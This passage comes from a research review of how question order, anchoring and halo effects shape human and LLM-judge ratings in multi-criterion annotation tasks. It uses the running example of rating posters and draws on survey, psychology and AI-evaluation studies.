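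The poster task, with two sub-dimensions, falls between these cases, and "several" is too vague to settle which one applies. The wording of the final question may matter more. In the TypeScore study, two questions also came first, but the overall question listed the qualities to weigh together. A question worded that way is a request for a summary and leaves little room for subtraction, so on this theory the overall choices should have moved towards the earlier ones.

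Raters may also weight the parts unequally. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues had Japanese and American participants rate several areas of their lives before or after rating life in general. The Americans gave more weight than the Japanese to the areas they were most satisfied with, particularly when they had rated the separate areas first. Overall, the Japanese tended to give more weight to their worst areas. If the same difference applied to posters, one group of raters might forgive a missing address because the lettering is superb while another group would not, and rating the parts first could widen the gap between them.

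### How well the life-satisfaction effects have held up

The early experiments used small groups, and their main result did not replicate in a much larger study. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the basic comparison from Schwarz and colleagues with 7,460 people. The correlation between relationship satisfaction and life satisfaction was slightly lower when the relationship question came first, the reverse of the original result.

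| Experiment | People | Specific question | Correlation, general question first | Correlation, specific question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strack and colleagues, first experiment | 180 in three groups | Happiness with dating | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Strack and colleagues, second experiment | 180 in three groups | Number of dates per month | −0.12 | 0.66 |
| Schwarz and colleagues | 100 | Satisfaction with relationship | 0.32 | 0.67 |
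| Klein and colleagues, everyone | 7,460 | Satisfaction with relationship | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Klein and colleagues, this task first | 470 | Satisfaction with relationship | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Participants in Klein and colleagues' project completed several unrelated experiments in one session, and earlier tasks might have blurred an effect that depends on context. The last row of the table addresses this concern by covering only the sites where people did this task first, as in the original study. At those sites, the two question orders gave the same correlation. This smaller sample leaves room for a modest effect in either direction, but not for one as large as the original study's central estimate. That estimate was itself very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from almost nothing to nearly twice the reported size.

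FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the attempt by Klein and colleagues as the only replication of the study and marks it as failed. They tested only the two question orders, so their result casts doubt on assimilation after one specific question but does not test the predictions about joint introductions or several specific questions.

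Other evidence on life satisfaction also suggests small effects. Schimmack and Oishi's 2005 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found a small average effect that varied from study to study. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* used a survey that asked people about their life satisfaction more than once in a single interview. The questions in between had only small effects on the final answer, and where the life satisfaction question appeared in the interview made little difference.

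One likely reason is that people already know what matters in their lives. A person judging life as a whole may think of a partner even if no one has just mentioned the relationship. The correlation of 0.44 among Klein and colleagues' general-first participants fits this explanation, since their relationships already counted before the researchers asked about them. Schwarz and Bless also expect context to matter little when people can recall an earlier judgement.

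A rater seeing two new posters has no earlier judgement to recall, so order might influence judgements of posters more than judgements of life satisfaction. But the rater can also look at the posters again before choosing, instead of relying on whatever comes to mind, and this might reduce the influence of order. We cannot tell from the life-satisfaction studies which effect is stronger. Because of these differences, a correlation of 0.55 or 0.67 from a small experiment is not a safe forecast for an annotation project.

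On the blog Replication Index, Schimmack raises a broader objection to this research. Experiments that deliberately bring something to mind can show that people may use it, but not how people judge their lives in an ordinary survey. The objection has less force for staged annotation, because annotators answer the sub-dimension questions immediately before every overall judgement, so the normal task itself brings the sub-dimensions to mind.

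### Order effects that appear in many countries

The evidence for contrast is stronger, at least for one well-known pair of questions about abortion. Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children, and whether it should be legal when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support for legal abortion in the married woman's case was 60.7% when that question came first and 48.1% when it came second. Support in the case of a defect was about the same in either position.

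Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated this experiment between 2013 and 2015 in 14 samples from 12 countries. Support for the woman who wants no more children fell significantly in 12 of the 14. The fall was 10.2 points in one American sample, 12.7 in Britain and more than 20 in both German samples. The other two were a second American sample, where the fall was smaller and not statistically significant, and Japan, where support did not change significantly.

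One explanation is subtraction, in which people who have just answered about birth defects may assume that the next question concerns a woman with some other reason for an abortion. The alternative is perceptual contrast. Just as a moderately heavy weight feels light after a very heavy one, wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason right after one that most people find compelling. Both explanations require people to find a birth defect a much more persuasive reason than wanting no more children. But in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, people supported abortion almost equally in both cases when each question came first, and the order effect still appeared. Stark and colleagues conclude that something else may have caused it there, and possibly elsewhere. An earlier study by Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber also weakened the case for subtraction, because nobody mentioned birth defects when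 asked to explain their answers about the woman who wanted no more children.

Stark and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which people move their second answer towards their first to be fair. In 1947, 14% of Americans would have let businesses contribute to political campaigns when that question came first, and 24% when it followed a question about labour unions. Support for contributions by unions was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it came second. People seem to have felt obliged to treat the second side as they had treated the first. In the four countries where people now clearly favour one side, as the original experiment required, the effect on answers about businesses was 4 to 6 points. The effect on answers about unions was similar in the United States and Canada but small and not significant in the Netherlands and Britain.

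Schuman and Kalton reviewed a large number of questionnaire experiments in 1985 and concluded that order effects were less frequent than one might expect and arose only in special circumstances. When they occur, the effects can be large. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters when asked that first, but 73% said so after answering whether a Communist country should admit American reporters.

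## How an earlier score pulls a later one

A rater who has just scored a poster's looks has thought about its lettering and also chosen a number on a scale. That number may affect the next answer separately from those thoughts. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which a number already seen or given pulls a later numerical judgement towards it.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although participants could see that the number came from a wheel. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have since found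 anchoring in courtroom sentencing, negotiations and property valuation, even among experts and people who know about the effect.

Another experiment in the same 1974 article is closer to staged annotation, because the participants produced the anchor themselves. Students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so those who began with 8 × 7 started from a much higher figure.

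### Three explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Suppose a rater gives poster A a 6 out of 7 for looks and must then score its overall quality on the same scale. The rater starts at 6, takes off a point for a missing address, and stops at 5 because 5 seems defensible. Without the earlier 6, the same rater might have settled on 4.

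A second account concerns memory. In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler argued that people who compare a quantity with an anchor consider whether the two might be equal, and so recall facts that fit the anchor. They then base their estimate on those facts. In one test, the researchers asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than a given figure, then asked for either its height or its width. The anchor had less effect on estimates of width, as one would expect if people had recalled facts about height.

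This account resembles assimilation through recall but only partly fits staged annotation. The rater looks at the lettering before choosing a 6, so the supporting evidence is already in mind, and nobody asks whether the poster deserves more or less than a 6. The rater also moves from judging looks to judging overall quality. This is a smaller change than moving from height to width, because looks are part of overall quality. A score for looks should therefore pull an overall score less than it would pull a second score for looks.

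In 2012, Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon offered a third explanation, that an anchor often changes how people use the response scale without changing their opinion of the object. For example, people who have just estimated the weight of a much smaller animal tend to give a lower figure in pounds for a giraffe. They may imagine the giraffe to be just as heavy, but 1,000 pounds sounds like more after they have been thinking in small numbers of pounds. Frederick and Mochon found that the effect stayed within the scale people had just used and did not spread to related judgements on other scales. In the poster task, a rater who has just written a 6 may feel that a 3 is harsh and write a 4 without thinking any better of the poster.

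The three accounts have different implications when the overall judgement is a choice between two posters. Scale distortion does not apply, because the rater no longer picks a number. Adjustment could still occur in a looser form, since a rater who has scored A at 6 and B at 4 may start by assuming that A is better and need a good reason to reverse that view. Selective recall could affect a choice as easily as a score. Strictly numerical anchoring is therefore a larger risk for tasks such as HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters gave five scores in a row on five-point scales, than for a final comparison without numbers.

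### A rater's own number and someone else's

A rater's score for looks differs from the wheel's number in two ways that matter. The score comes from the rater rather than from outside, and it is relevant to the next question, while the wheel's number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied people who estimate by starting from a number they thought of themselves. For example, many Americans asked when George Washington became president start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move to a later year because they know 1776 is too early. They found that these people moved further from their starting point when offered money for accuracy or warned about the bias. The same measures made no difference when the experimenters supplied the anchor, which suggested that self-generated anchors have their effect through adjustment and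 supplied ones through selective recall. In 2010, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson complicated this division by showing that people paid for accuracy also moved further from supplied anchors, provided they were confident about which direction to move.

A rater's 6 for looks differs from 1776, however, because the rater thinks it is correct. It answers one question and may then become the starting point for another. The rater may also want the two answers to look consistent, especially when a supervisor can see both, a pressure people don't feel with a number from a wheel.

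Any movement towards the wheel's number is an error because the number is irrelevant. The effect of an earlier score for looks is harder to judge because looks are relevant to the overall score. A beautiful poster should score higher overall, so some agreement between the two scores is correct. The overall score is wrong only if it moves further towards the score for looks than the client's priorities justify.

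The effect is also harder to detect when the anchor is the rater's own earlier score. Experimenters can randomly assign people to see 10 or 65, but they can't randomly assign what a rater sincerely thinks of a poster's lettering. They can only randomise whether they ask for the first score at all, so they need a comparison group that gives only an overall score.

### Updating an opinion one piece at a time

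Anchoring accounts usually involve one earlier number, whereas a rater with five sub-dimensions takes in several pieces of evidence in a row. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of this process, the belief-adjustment model. In it, each opinion becomes the anchor for the next:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k · [s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the person's opinion after the kth piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S_(k−1) is their opinion before that piece. The term s(x_k) is the person's assessment of the new evidence, R is the reference point for that assessment, and w_k is the weight the evidence receives. When people treat evidence as counting for or against something, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1.

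The weight w_k depends on the current opinion, S_(k−1). It is α · S_(k−1) for unfavourable evidence and β · (1 − S_(k−1)) for favourable evidence, where α and β, both between 0 and 1, express how sensitive the person is to each kind. Unfavourable evidence therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and favourable evidence raises a low opinion more than a high one. Hogarth and Einhorn called this a contrast effect.

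Suppose a rater judges poster A on its lettering (+0.4), its composition (+0.2) and its missing address (−0.4). The rater starts at 0.50, and α and β are both 1.

| Step | Address last | Opinion | Address first | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |
| 1 | Lettering, +0.4 | 0.70 | Missing address, −0.4 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Composition, +0.2 | 0.76 | Lettering, +0.4 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Missing address, −0.4 | 0.46 | Composition, +0.2 | 0.66 |

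The same three facts leave the poster below the midpoint when the address fault comes last and well above it when the fault comes first. Coming last, the fault lowers the opinion by 0.30 (0.76 − 0.76 × 0.4). Coming first, it lowers the opinion by only 0.20 (0.50 − 0.50 × 0.4), and the lettering then raises it by 0.28 instead of 0.20 because it follows the fault. Order matters only when the evidence is mixed. If the rater considers just the lettering and the composition, the opinion ends at 0.76 in either order.

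Psychologists call an advantage for late evidence recency and an advantage for early evidence primacy. The model predicts recency when people state an opinion after every piece of mixed evidence, as in the table. If they wait until the end, they can combine the evidence first and adjust once. Here the three values add up to +0.2, and the opinion becomes 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.60, whatever the order. However, Hogarth and Einhorn reviewed earlier experiments and found mostly primacy when people judged a short series of simple items once at the end. They suggested that the first item tends to set the starting point. With complex evidence, people tend to update as they go even if nobody asks for an opinion until the end, which again produces recency.

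In a second version of the model, R is the current opinion, so each new item moves the opinion part of the way towards that item's value. If the first item sets the opinion and later items get weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the result is an ordinary average and order makes no difference. With a constant weight, the latest item counts too much.

Under this model, parts-first raters should give extra weight to the quality they scored last. Asking about fit to the brief just before the overall question would then hurt poster A more than asking about it first. But the people in Hogarth and Einhorn's framework revise one opinion repeatedly, whereas a rater scores looks, then fit, and may form no overall opinion until the last question. The step-by-step version applies only if raters form an overall opinion early and update it as they score. The TypeScore study shows no sign of recency, since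 its overall results matched those for text, which raters scored first. However, lettering was bound to matter in those images whatever the order.

### An anchor before or after the information

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) reports an experiment on the timing of an anchor. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions and methods in advance. They analysed the answers of 289 people who estimated eight quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi and the number of symphonies Mozart wrote. The anchors were clearly too high or too low. One group saw the anchor, then background information, then the question. The other group saw the background information before the anchor.

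The researchers measured the pull with an anchoring index:

index = |estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

If the true value is 100 and the anchor is 200, an estimate of 150 gives an index of 0.5. An estimate equal to the anchor gives 0, so a lower index means stronger anchoring. The average index was 0.51 when the anchor came before the information and 0.68 when it came after. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.52, or about half a standard deviation, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.79.

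The early anchor had more influence, although the late one was fresher in memory. This agrees with Hogarth and Einhorn's expectation of primacy when people make a single judgement at the end of a short series. In a second experiment, 175 people had to remember a number while making their estimates, and the anchor's position mattered more when that number had six digits than when it had two. An early anchor may have more influence because people with less attention to spare make less use of the information that follows it.

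A rater in staged annotation is more like someone in the anchor-after group, because the rater sees the poster before giving any score. On this evidence, the first score should pull less than a score displayed before the poster appeared. The experiment cannot show how much pull remains, because both groups saw an anchor. People who don't know a river's length will guess wrong even without an anchor, so an index of 0.68 does not mean that the anchor caused all the remaining error. The experimenters also supplied the anchors and deliberately made them implausible.

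### When a machine supplies the earlier answer

In many annotation projects, an AI system now proposes a label and a human rater accepts or corrects it. Unlike a random anchor, the suggestion usually contains some information, so accepting it can be sensible. But raters may also accept a suggestion when they would have given a better answer on their own.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen stated a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Everyone checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Half had to type in the right figure whenever they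 rejected a suggestion, and half could win a bonus for accuracy.

Having to supply a correction made people reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so the effect on accuracy was small. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions clearly affected responses to the remaining seven. People with favourable attitudes towards AI missed more of its errors.

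The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what to count. An earlier answer is harder to resist when checking it takes thought. Effort may matter in staged annotation too. For example, ImageReward required rankings to match earlier scores, so the easiest course for a rater who had changed their mind was to leave the scores alone.

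Every participant in this experiment saw suggestions, so the results show which conditions made people more or less likely to accept one, but not how much the suggestions changed the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered study, compared raters who worked unaided with raters who saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4. The raters read 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people rated each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

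Majorities of unaided raters agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. When raters saw those labels as suggestions, majorities agreed with 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the page displayed them. Unaided raters applied one label, for people who based their decisions on data, to 4 quotations, while raters who saw the suggestions as text applied it to 19. Raters who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster.

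Agreement among the raters rose as well. Without suggestions, the five raters unanimously endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 38% when the page highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in advance. This increase came from everyone having seen the same answer, although developers normally treat agreement as a sign of reliable labels. In a parts-first task, five raters who all score looks just before choosing a poster may likewise agree more often because the question has directed them to the same feature, whether or not it deserves the weight.

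The biased labels also made the model look more accurate. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against labels from unaided raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. The task was interpretive and had no answer key, so some of the changes to the labels may have been improvements. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts in several languages, avoided the problem by showing annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own first judgement.

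Neither experiment measures the effect of a rater's own earlier score. A rater can copy a suggestion because it answers the question they face, whereas their earlier score for looks answers a different question. The increase from 40% to over 80% is therefore a poor estimate of the effect in staged annotation, and probably far too high.

### Earlier scores in AI judges

Language models now do much of the rating, and many developers ask them to score several qualities of a response in one pass. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including any earlier scores. Order effects are unusually easy to study in AI judges because, unlike a person, a model can rate the same response again with an earlier score removed and no memory of the first attempt.

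AI judges are not good substitutes for human raters here, because a model does not get tired, leave an answer alone to save effort, or try to appear consistent to a supervisor. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) found that a higher anchor usually raised the estimates of six small language models, but cautioned that this does not imply that they share the mechanisms behind human anchoring. Experiments on AI judges can suggest designs worth testing on people, and they matter directly to projects that use AI labels, but they cannot establish the size or even the direction of the effect in human raters.

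Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single response. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores. GPT-4's scores barely distinguished the two qualities, although a summary can read smoothly and still get the facts wrong.

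That correlation alone does not prove that the first score influenced the second, since a single overall impression might have produced both of GPT-4's scores. Stureborg and colleagues therefore had an older model, GPT-3.5, score coherence at different places in the list. Its coherence scores matched the experts' best when coherence came first, with a rank correlation of 0.400, compared with 0.359 in third place and 0.368 in fourth. The earlier scores apparently made the coherence scores slightly worse.

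More recent experiments vary the earlier score directly. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a previous score, drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this information. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while the scores from one version of Llama 3.1 barely changed. With a pass mark of 4.0, the share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted fell by 22 percentage points.

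On a summarisation task, GPT-4.1's scores rose with the earlier score, just as estimates rose with the number on the wheel. But on one piece of creative writing, it lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have been reacting to the fact that an earlier attempt had fallen short, which was clear from either score. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment leaves open whether a high one would have raised the ratings.

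Warning a judge to ignore the earlier score helped in only one of two tests. On the summarisation task, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with no added instruction, by 0.46 with the warning, and by 0.63 when the prompt told it to reason step by step. In a separate task, GPT-4.1 judged whether marketing messages complied with a set of rules. A wrong label in the prompt reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label.

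Earlier scores can also come from the same questionnaire, which is the closest parallel to staged annotation. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that gives the same verdict on a criterion whichever other criteria accompany it, and calls any departure from this "interference". Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, tested for interference by having four OpenAI models score a description of a new business from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as the quality of the team and the finances. The models scored the criteria either in ten separate prompts or all in one prompt, 30 times each.

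Of the 40 combinations of model and criterion, 31 showed a statistically significant difference between separate and joint scoring. Most of the shifts were under 10 points, and the largest was about 15. When the researchers changed the order of the criteria in the joint prompt, all ten scores changed significantly for GPT-4o and for its smaller version, compared with five for GPT-5 and four for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5's largest shift was 4.5 points, compared with 12.3 for the smaller GPT-4o, so the newer models were steadier in this test. All of these figures come from a single text, so even with thirty repetitions they are weak evidence of how the models would respond to another.

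In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) used many more texts, with 96 stories and 400 news summaries that human raters had already scored. Six models scored each text on four or six criteria in one prompt, and the researchers rotated the order so that every criterion appeared in every position. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. For most models, the gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and the largest gap was 0.8. Averaging scores over several orders brought them closer to the human scores in half of the comparisons, and random orders worked about as well as perfectly balanced ones.

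Joint scoring can change verdicts and also make them less accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judging all criteria at once was less accurate than judging each one separately in seven of eight settings. When judging jointly, the smaller of its two judges was also more likely to mark a criterion as met, and the size of this increase depended on the criterion's place in the list.

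Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found less reason for concern in newer models. They compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a cheaper kind of automatic judge on nine sets of human-rated material, including student essays and chatbot replies. The study's main conclusions about accuracy, cost and shared errors were the same whether the three models saw all the criteria together or one at a time. Individual scores may still have changed, since a judge can be equally accurate in both formats while giving different answers.

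## How one impression spreads across separate ratings

Two scores can agree because the first influenced the second, or because both came from the same impression. A rater who loves poster A on sight may score it highly for looks and then for fit to the brief, even though the required address is missing. Psychologists call this the halo effect. One impression influences the ratings of separate qualities, so the ratings agree more than the qualities themselves do.

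Edward Thorndike gave the effect its name in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with ratings of physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men themselves, and concluded that judges formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every score.

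Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that correlations between ratings cannot alone prove that one judgement influenced another. People with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. A rater's tastes in personality and looks may also be related. For example, a football player may like hearty personalities and muscular builds, while a drama student may prefer wit and a lean face. Each would give the men they find likeable high scores for looks, even if neither judgement influenced the other.

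Nisbett and Wilson ran an experiment with 118 students at the University of Michigan. Each student watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who was warm and enthusiastic in one and cold and distrustful in the other. The students first rated how much they would like him as a teacher, then how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent. The average liking score was 5.48 out of 8 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students found his appearance appealing in the warm version and irritating in the cold one. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so the difference was not due to him looking better in the warm version.

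Most of the students denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking raters whether a poster's beauty swayed their other scores is therefore a poor check for halo. Every student gave the overall rating first, so the experiment also shows that this order does not prevent halo in the part ratings. Because no group rated the parts first, it cannot show whether stating an overall opinion made the halo stronger.

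### Agreement that is real and agreement that raters add

Some agreement between ratings reflects a real link between the qualities being rated. A skilled designer may make posters that are beautiful and follow the brief, so ratings for looks and for fit with the brief will tend to rise together. Researchers call this true halo, and the extra agreement that comes from the rater illusory halo.

A simple model shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose that each score is the poster's actual quality plus h times the rater's general impression, and that the impression comes from something irrelevant, such as a favourite colour. If looks, fit and the impression all vary by the same amount, and looks and fit have a true correlation of ρ, the correlation between the two scores is:

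correlation = (ρ + h²) / (1 + h²)

If the true correlation ρ is 0.3 and the halo h is 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.44. A rater with no halo would produce the same correlation if ρ were 0.44.

Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, describe two study designs that can help. One compares ordinary raters with experts, who are assumed to be less prone to halo, as Stureborg and colleagues did when they compared GPT-4 with human experts. The other has a different rater score each quality. Lai and colleagues found in 2015 that this may reduce illusory halo, but it doesn't always remove it, because the same feature can impress everyone. If five people each score one quality of poster A, its lettering may still raise all five scores.

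AI judges clearly show a halo effect even when they score one quality at a time, with no earlier score to influence them. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) had models score texts this way, then separated the texts where the scored quality was about as good as the others from those where it was much better or worse. A judge with no halo effect should match human scores equally well in both groups. When three models judged whether news summaries were consistent with the original articles, their correlations with human scores differed by 0.12 to 0.22 between the groups. The gap was only 0.05 to 0.06 for a method that split each summary into small claims and checked them individually. Deleting irrelevant remarks from a judge's written reasoning before it gave a score also reduced the halo effect.

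Halo does not always make ratings worse. In *Nature and consequences of halo error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) argued that the effects of halo were often unclear, and proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. In staged annotation, the harm depends on what developers do with the scores. Inflated agreement between the scores for looks and fit may do little damage if developers train only on the final choice. But if they use the scores to find out why poster A won, halo can give them the wrong reason, as when raters of AI text mark down factuality because an answer is irrelevant.

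Choosing qualities that have little to do with each other may not help either. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found no relationship between how strongly the qualities were actually correlated and how much halo raters added.

### Three causes, and what order should do to each

In 1990 Fisicaro and Lance distinguished three ways in which halo could arise. Each implies something different about question order.

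In the general impression model, a rater forms an opinion of the whole poster before reading any question, and that opinion shapes every score, so moving the overall question to the front should change the overall judgement very little. The part scores would still show the halo effect, and might agree even more closely because the rater would now have an explicit overall score to match.

In the salient dimension model, one striking quality influences the ratings of the others. If the lettering is so good that everyone notices it immediately, question order again makes little difference. But a question can itself make a quality stand out. Then asking about looks first should raise a beautiful poster's score for fit and its chance of winning overall, while asking about fit first should make the missing address hurt the poster more.

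The inadequate discrimination model applies when raters can't tell the qualities apart, perhaps because the guidelines are vague or the raters are tired. Someone who sees no difference between "coherence" and "clarity" will give both the same score in either order, so clearer definitions should help more than reordering the questions. Still, placing similar questions side by side might blur the qualities further, or it might lead raters to look for a difference, as the students in Mannheim apparently did with happiness and satisfaction.

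The general impression model has the best support. Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, designed rating conditions to produce halo from a salient quality or from poor discrimination, but still found halo from a general impression. If the same is true of posters, many raters already have a favourite when they reach the first question, which limits how far the sub-dimension ratings can move their choice. Those ratings could still contaminate the overall choice, but halo research mostly measures the opposite effect, of the whole on the parts. A rater may like poster A at first sight, score it higher for fit as a result, and then change their mind on finding that the address is missing.

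### Changing the order of criteria in essay marking

The closest experiments on order and halo come from research on how people mark essays written by English learners. Markers often use a rubric, a grid with a column of descriptions for each criterion. In 2015, Winke and Lim tracked markers' eye movements and found that they looked longest at the leftmost column, content, and least at the rightmost, mechanics. Column position may not explain this difference, because markers may have looked most at content if they thought it mattered most.

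In Ballard's *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition* (2017), 31 novice raters learned a rubric and scored 20 essays. Five weeks later they learned the same rubric with its columns in reverse order and scored the same essays again. A criterion's position affected how important the raters thought it was, how much of its description they remembered, how long they looked at it and how severely they scored it. The effects were strongest in the two outer columns and varied with the criterion.

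Ballard's result suggests how order could influence an overall judgement even if the part scores barely change. Raters who always see looks in the first column may come to believe that looks matter most, and choose accordingly. However, a grid differs from a staged task because raters can see all its columns at once.

In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing assessment*, Kim (2020) had twelve trained Korean novice raters score 30 essays about smoking in restaurants, most of them stronger on some criteria than on others. The raters saw four criteria one at a time, scored each from 1 to 7, and could not go back to change a score. The standard order was content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. The raters also scored the criteria in reverse order and in random order, in sessions about a week apart, and the sequence of sessions varied between groups. Kim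 excluded one rater for erratic scoring.

| Measure | Standard order | Reverse order | Random order | Sign of less halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between criteria | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 | Lower |
| Separation index | 4.68 | 4.36 | 6.44 | Higher |
| Average variance among one essay's four scores | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 | Higher |
| Raters with suspiciously predictable scores, out of 11 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Lower |

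Kim concludes, mainly from the separation index, that random order reduced the halo. This index compares the differences in difficulty between criteria with the measurement error, so a higher value means that raters treated the criteria as more distinct. Kim attributes this to the way the standard and reverse orders both keep similar criteria together, with content next to organisation and vocabulary next to language use, so that an impression from one could easily spread to its neighbour.

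The other measures give this conclusion little support. The average correlation was only slightly lower in random order, the scores for a single essay varied most in the standard order, and the reverse order had the fewest raters with suspiciously predictable scores. The separation index rose largely because raters marked organisation more harshly in random order, averaging 3.26 compared with 3.47 and 3.49 in the other two orders. This moved the average scores for the criteria further apart, but does not mean that raters became better at telling which essays were well organised and which had good vocabulary. Two raters had suspiciously predictable scores in all three orders, so part of the halo seems to have depended on the rater rather than the order.

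A larger difference appeared between the novices and four experts who had scored the same essays earlier. Correlations between pairs of criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 for the experts and from 0.60 to 0.90 for the novices. The experts had scored one criterion per session, with sessions at least a week apart, so their lower correlations may be a reason to rate one quality at a time across many outputs. But the experts also had years of teaching experience, and Kim's design cannot separate the effect of experience from that of the scoring schedule. Nobody gave an overall score, so the study does not directly measure contamination.

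### Whether good looks make a design seem easier to use

Looks are a likely source of halo in the poster task because a rater sees them at a glance, before reading the brief. Kurosu and Kashimura studied a similar case in 1995. They asked people in Japan to rate 26 screen layouts for a cash machine and found a correlation of 0.59 between how beautiful a layout looked and how easy it seemed to use.

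Tractinsky (1997), in *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability*, expected a weaker link between looks and apparent usability in Israel, but the correlation among 104 engineering students was 0.92. These students rated both qualities of each layout before moving to the next, so one rating could have influenced the other. Tractinsky therefore had 81 other students rate all 26 layouts on one quality and then all 26 on the other, with half starting with looks. A third experiment separated the ratings in the same way for 108 students working on individual computers. The link remained strong in both experiments, although comparisons across the experiments suggested that rating the two qualities together had strengthened it somewhat.

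The correlation of 0.92 is a poor guide to one rater's halo for two reasons. Tractinsky averaged each layout's scores across all the students, which removes much of the variation between individuals. The layouts also contained the same parts in different arrangements, and a tidy arrangement may really be both prettier and easier to use, so some of the correlation could be true halo.

Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, tested whether the link would persist once people used the layouts. They asked 132 students to rate nine of the layouts for looks, ease of use and amount of information, with the layouts and questions in random order. Each student then worked with a layout they had rated high, medium or low for looks. For half of the students, the researchers added delays averaging nine seconds per task and buttons that did not respond to the first press.

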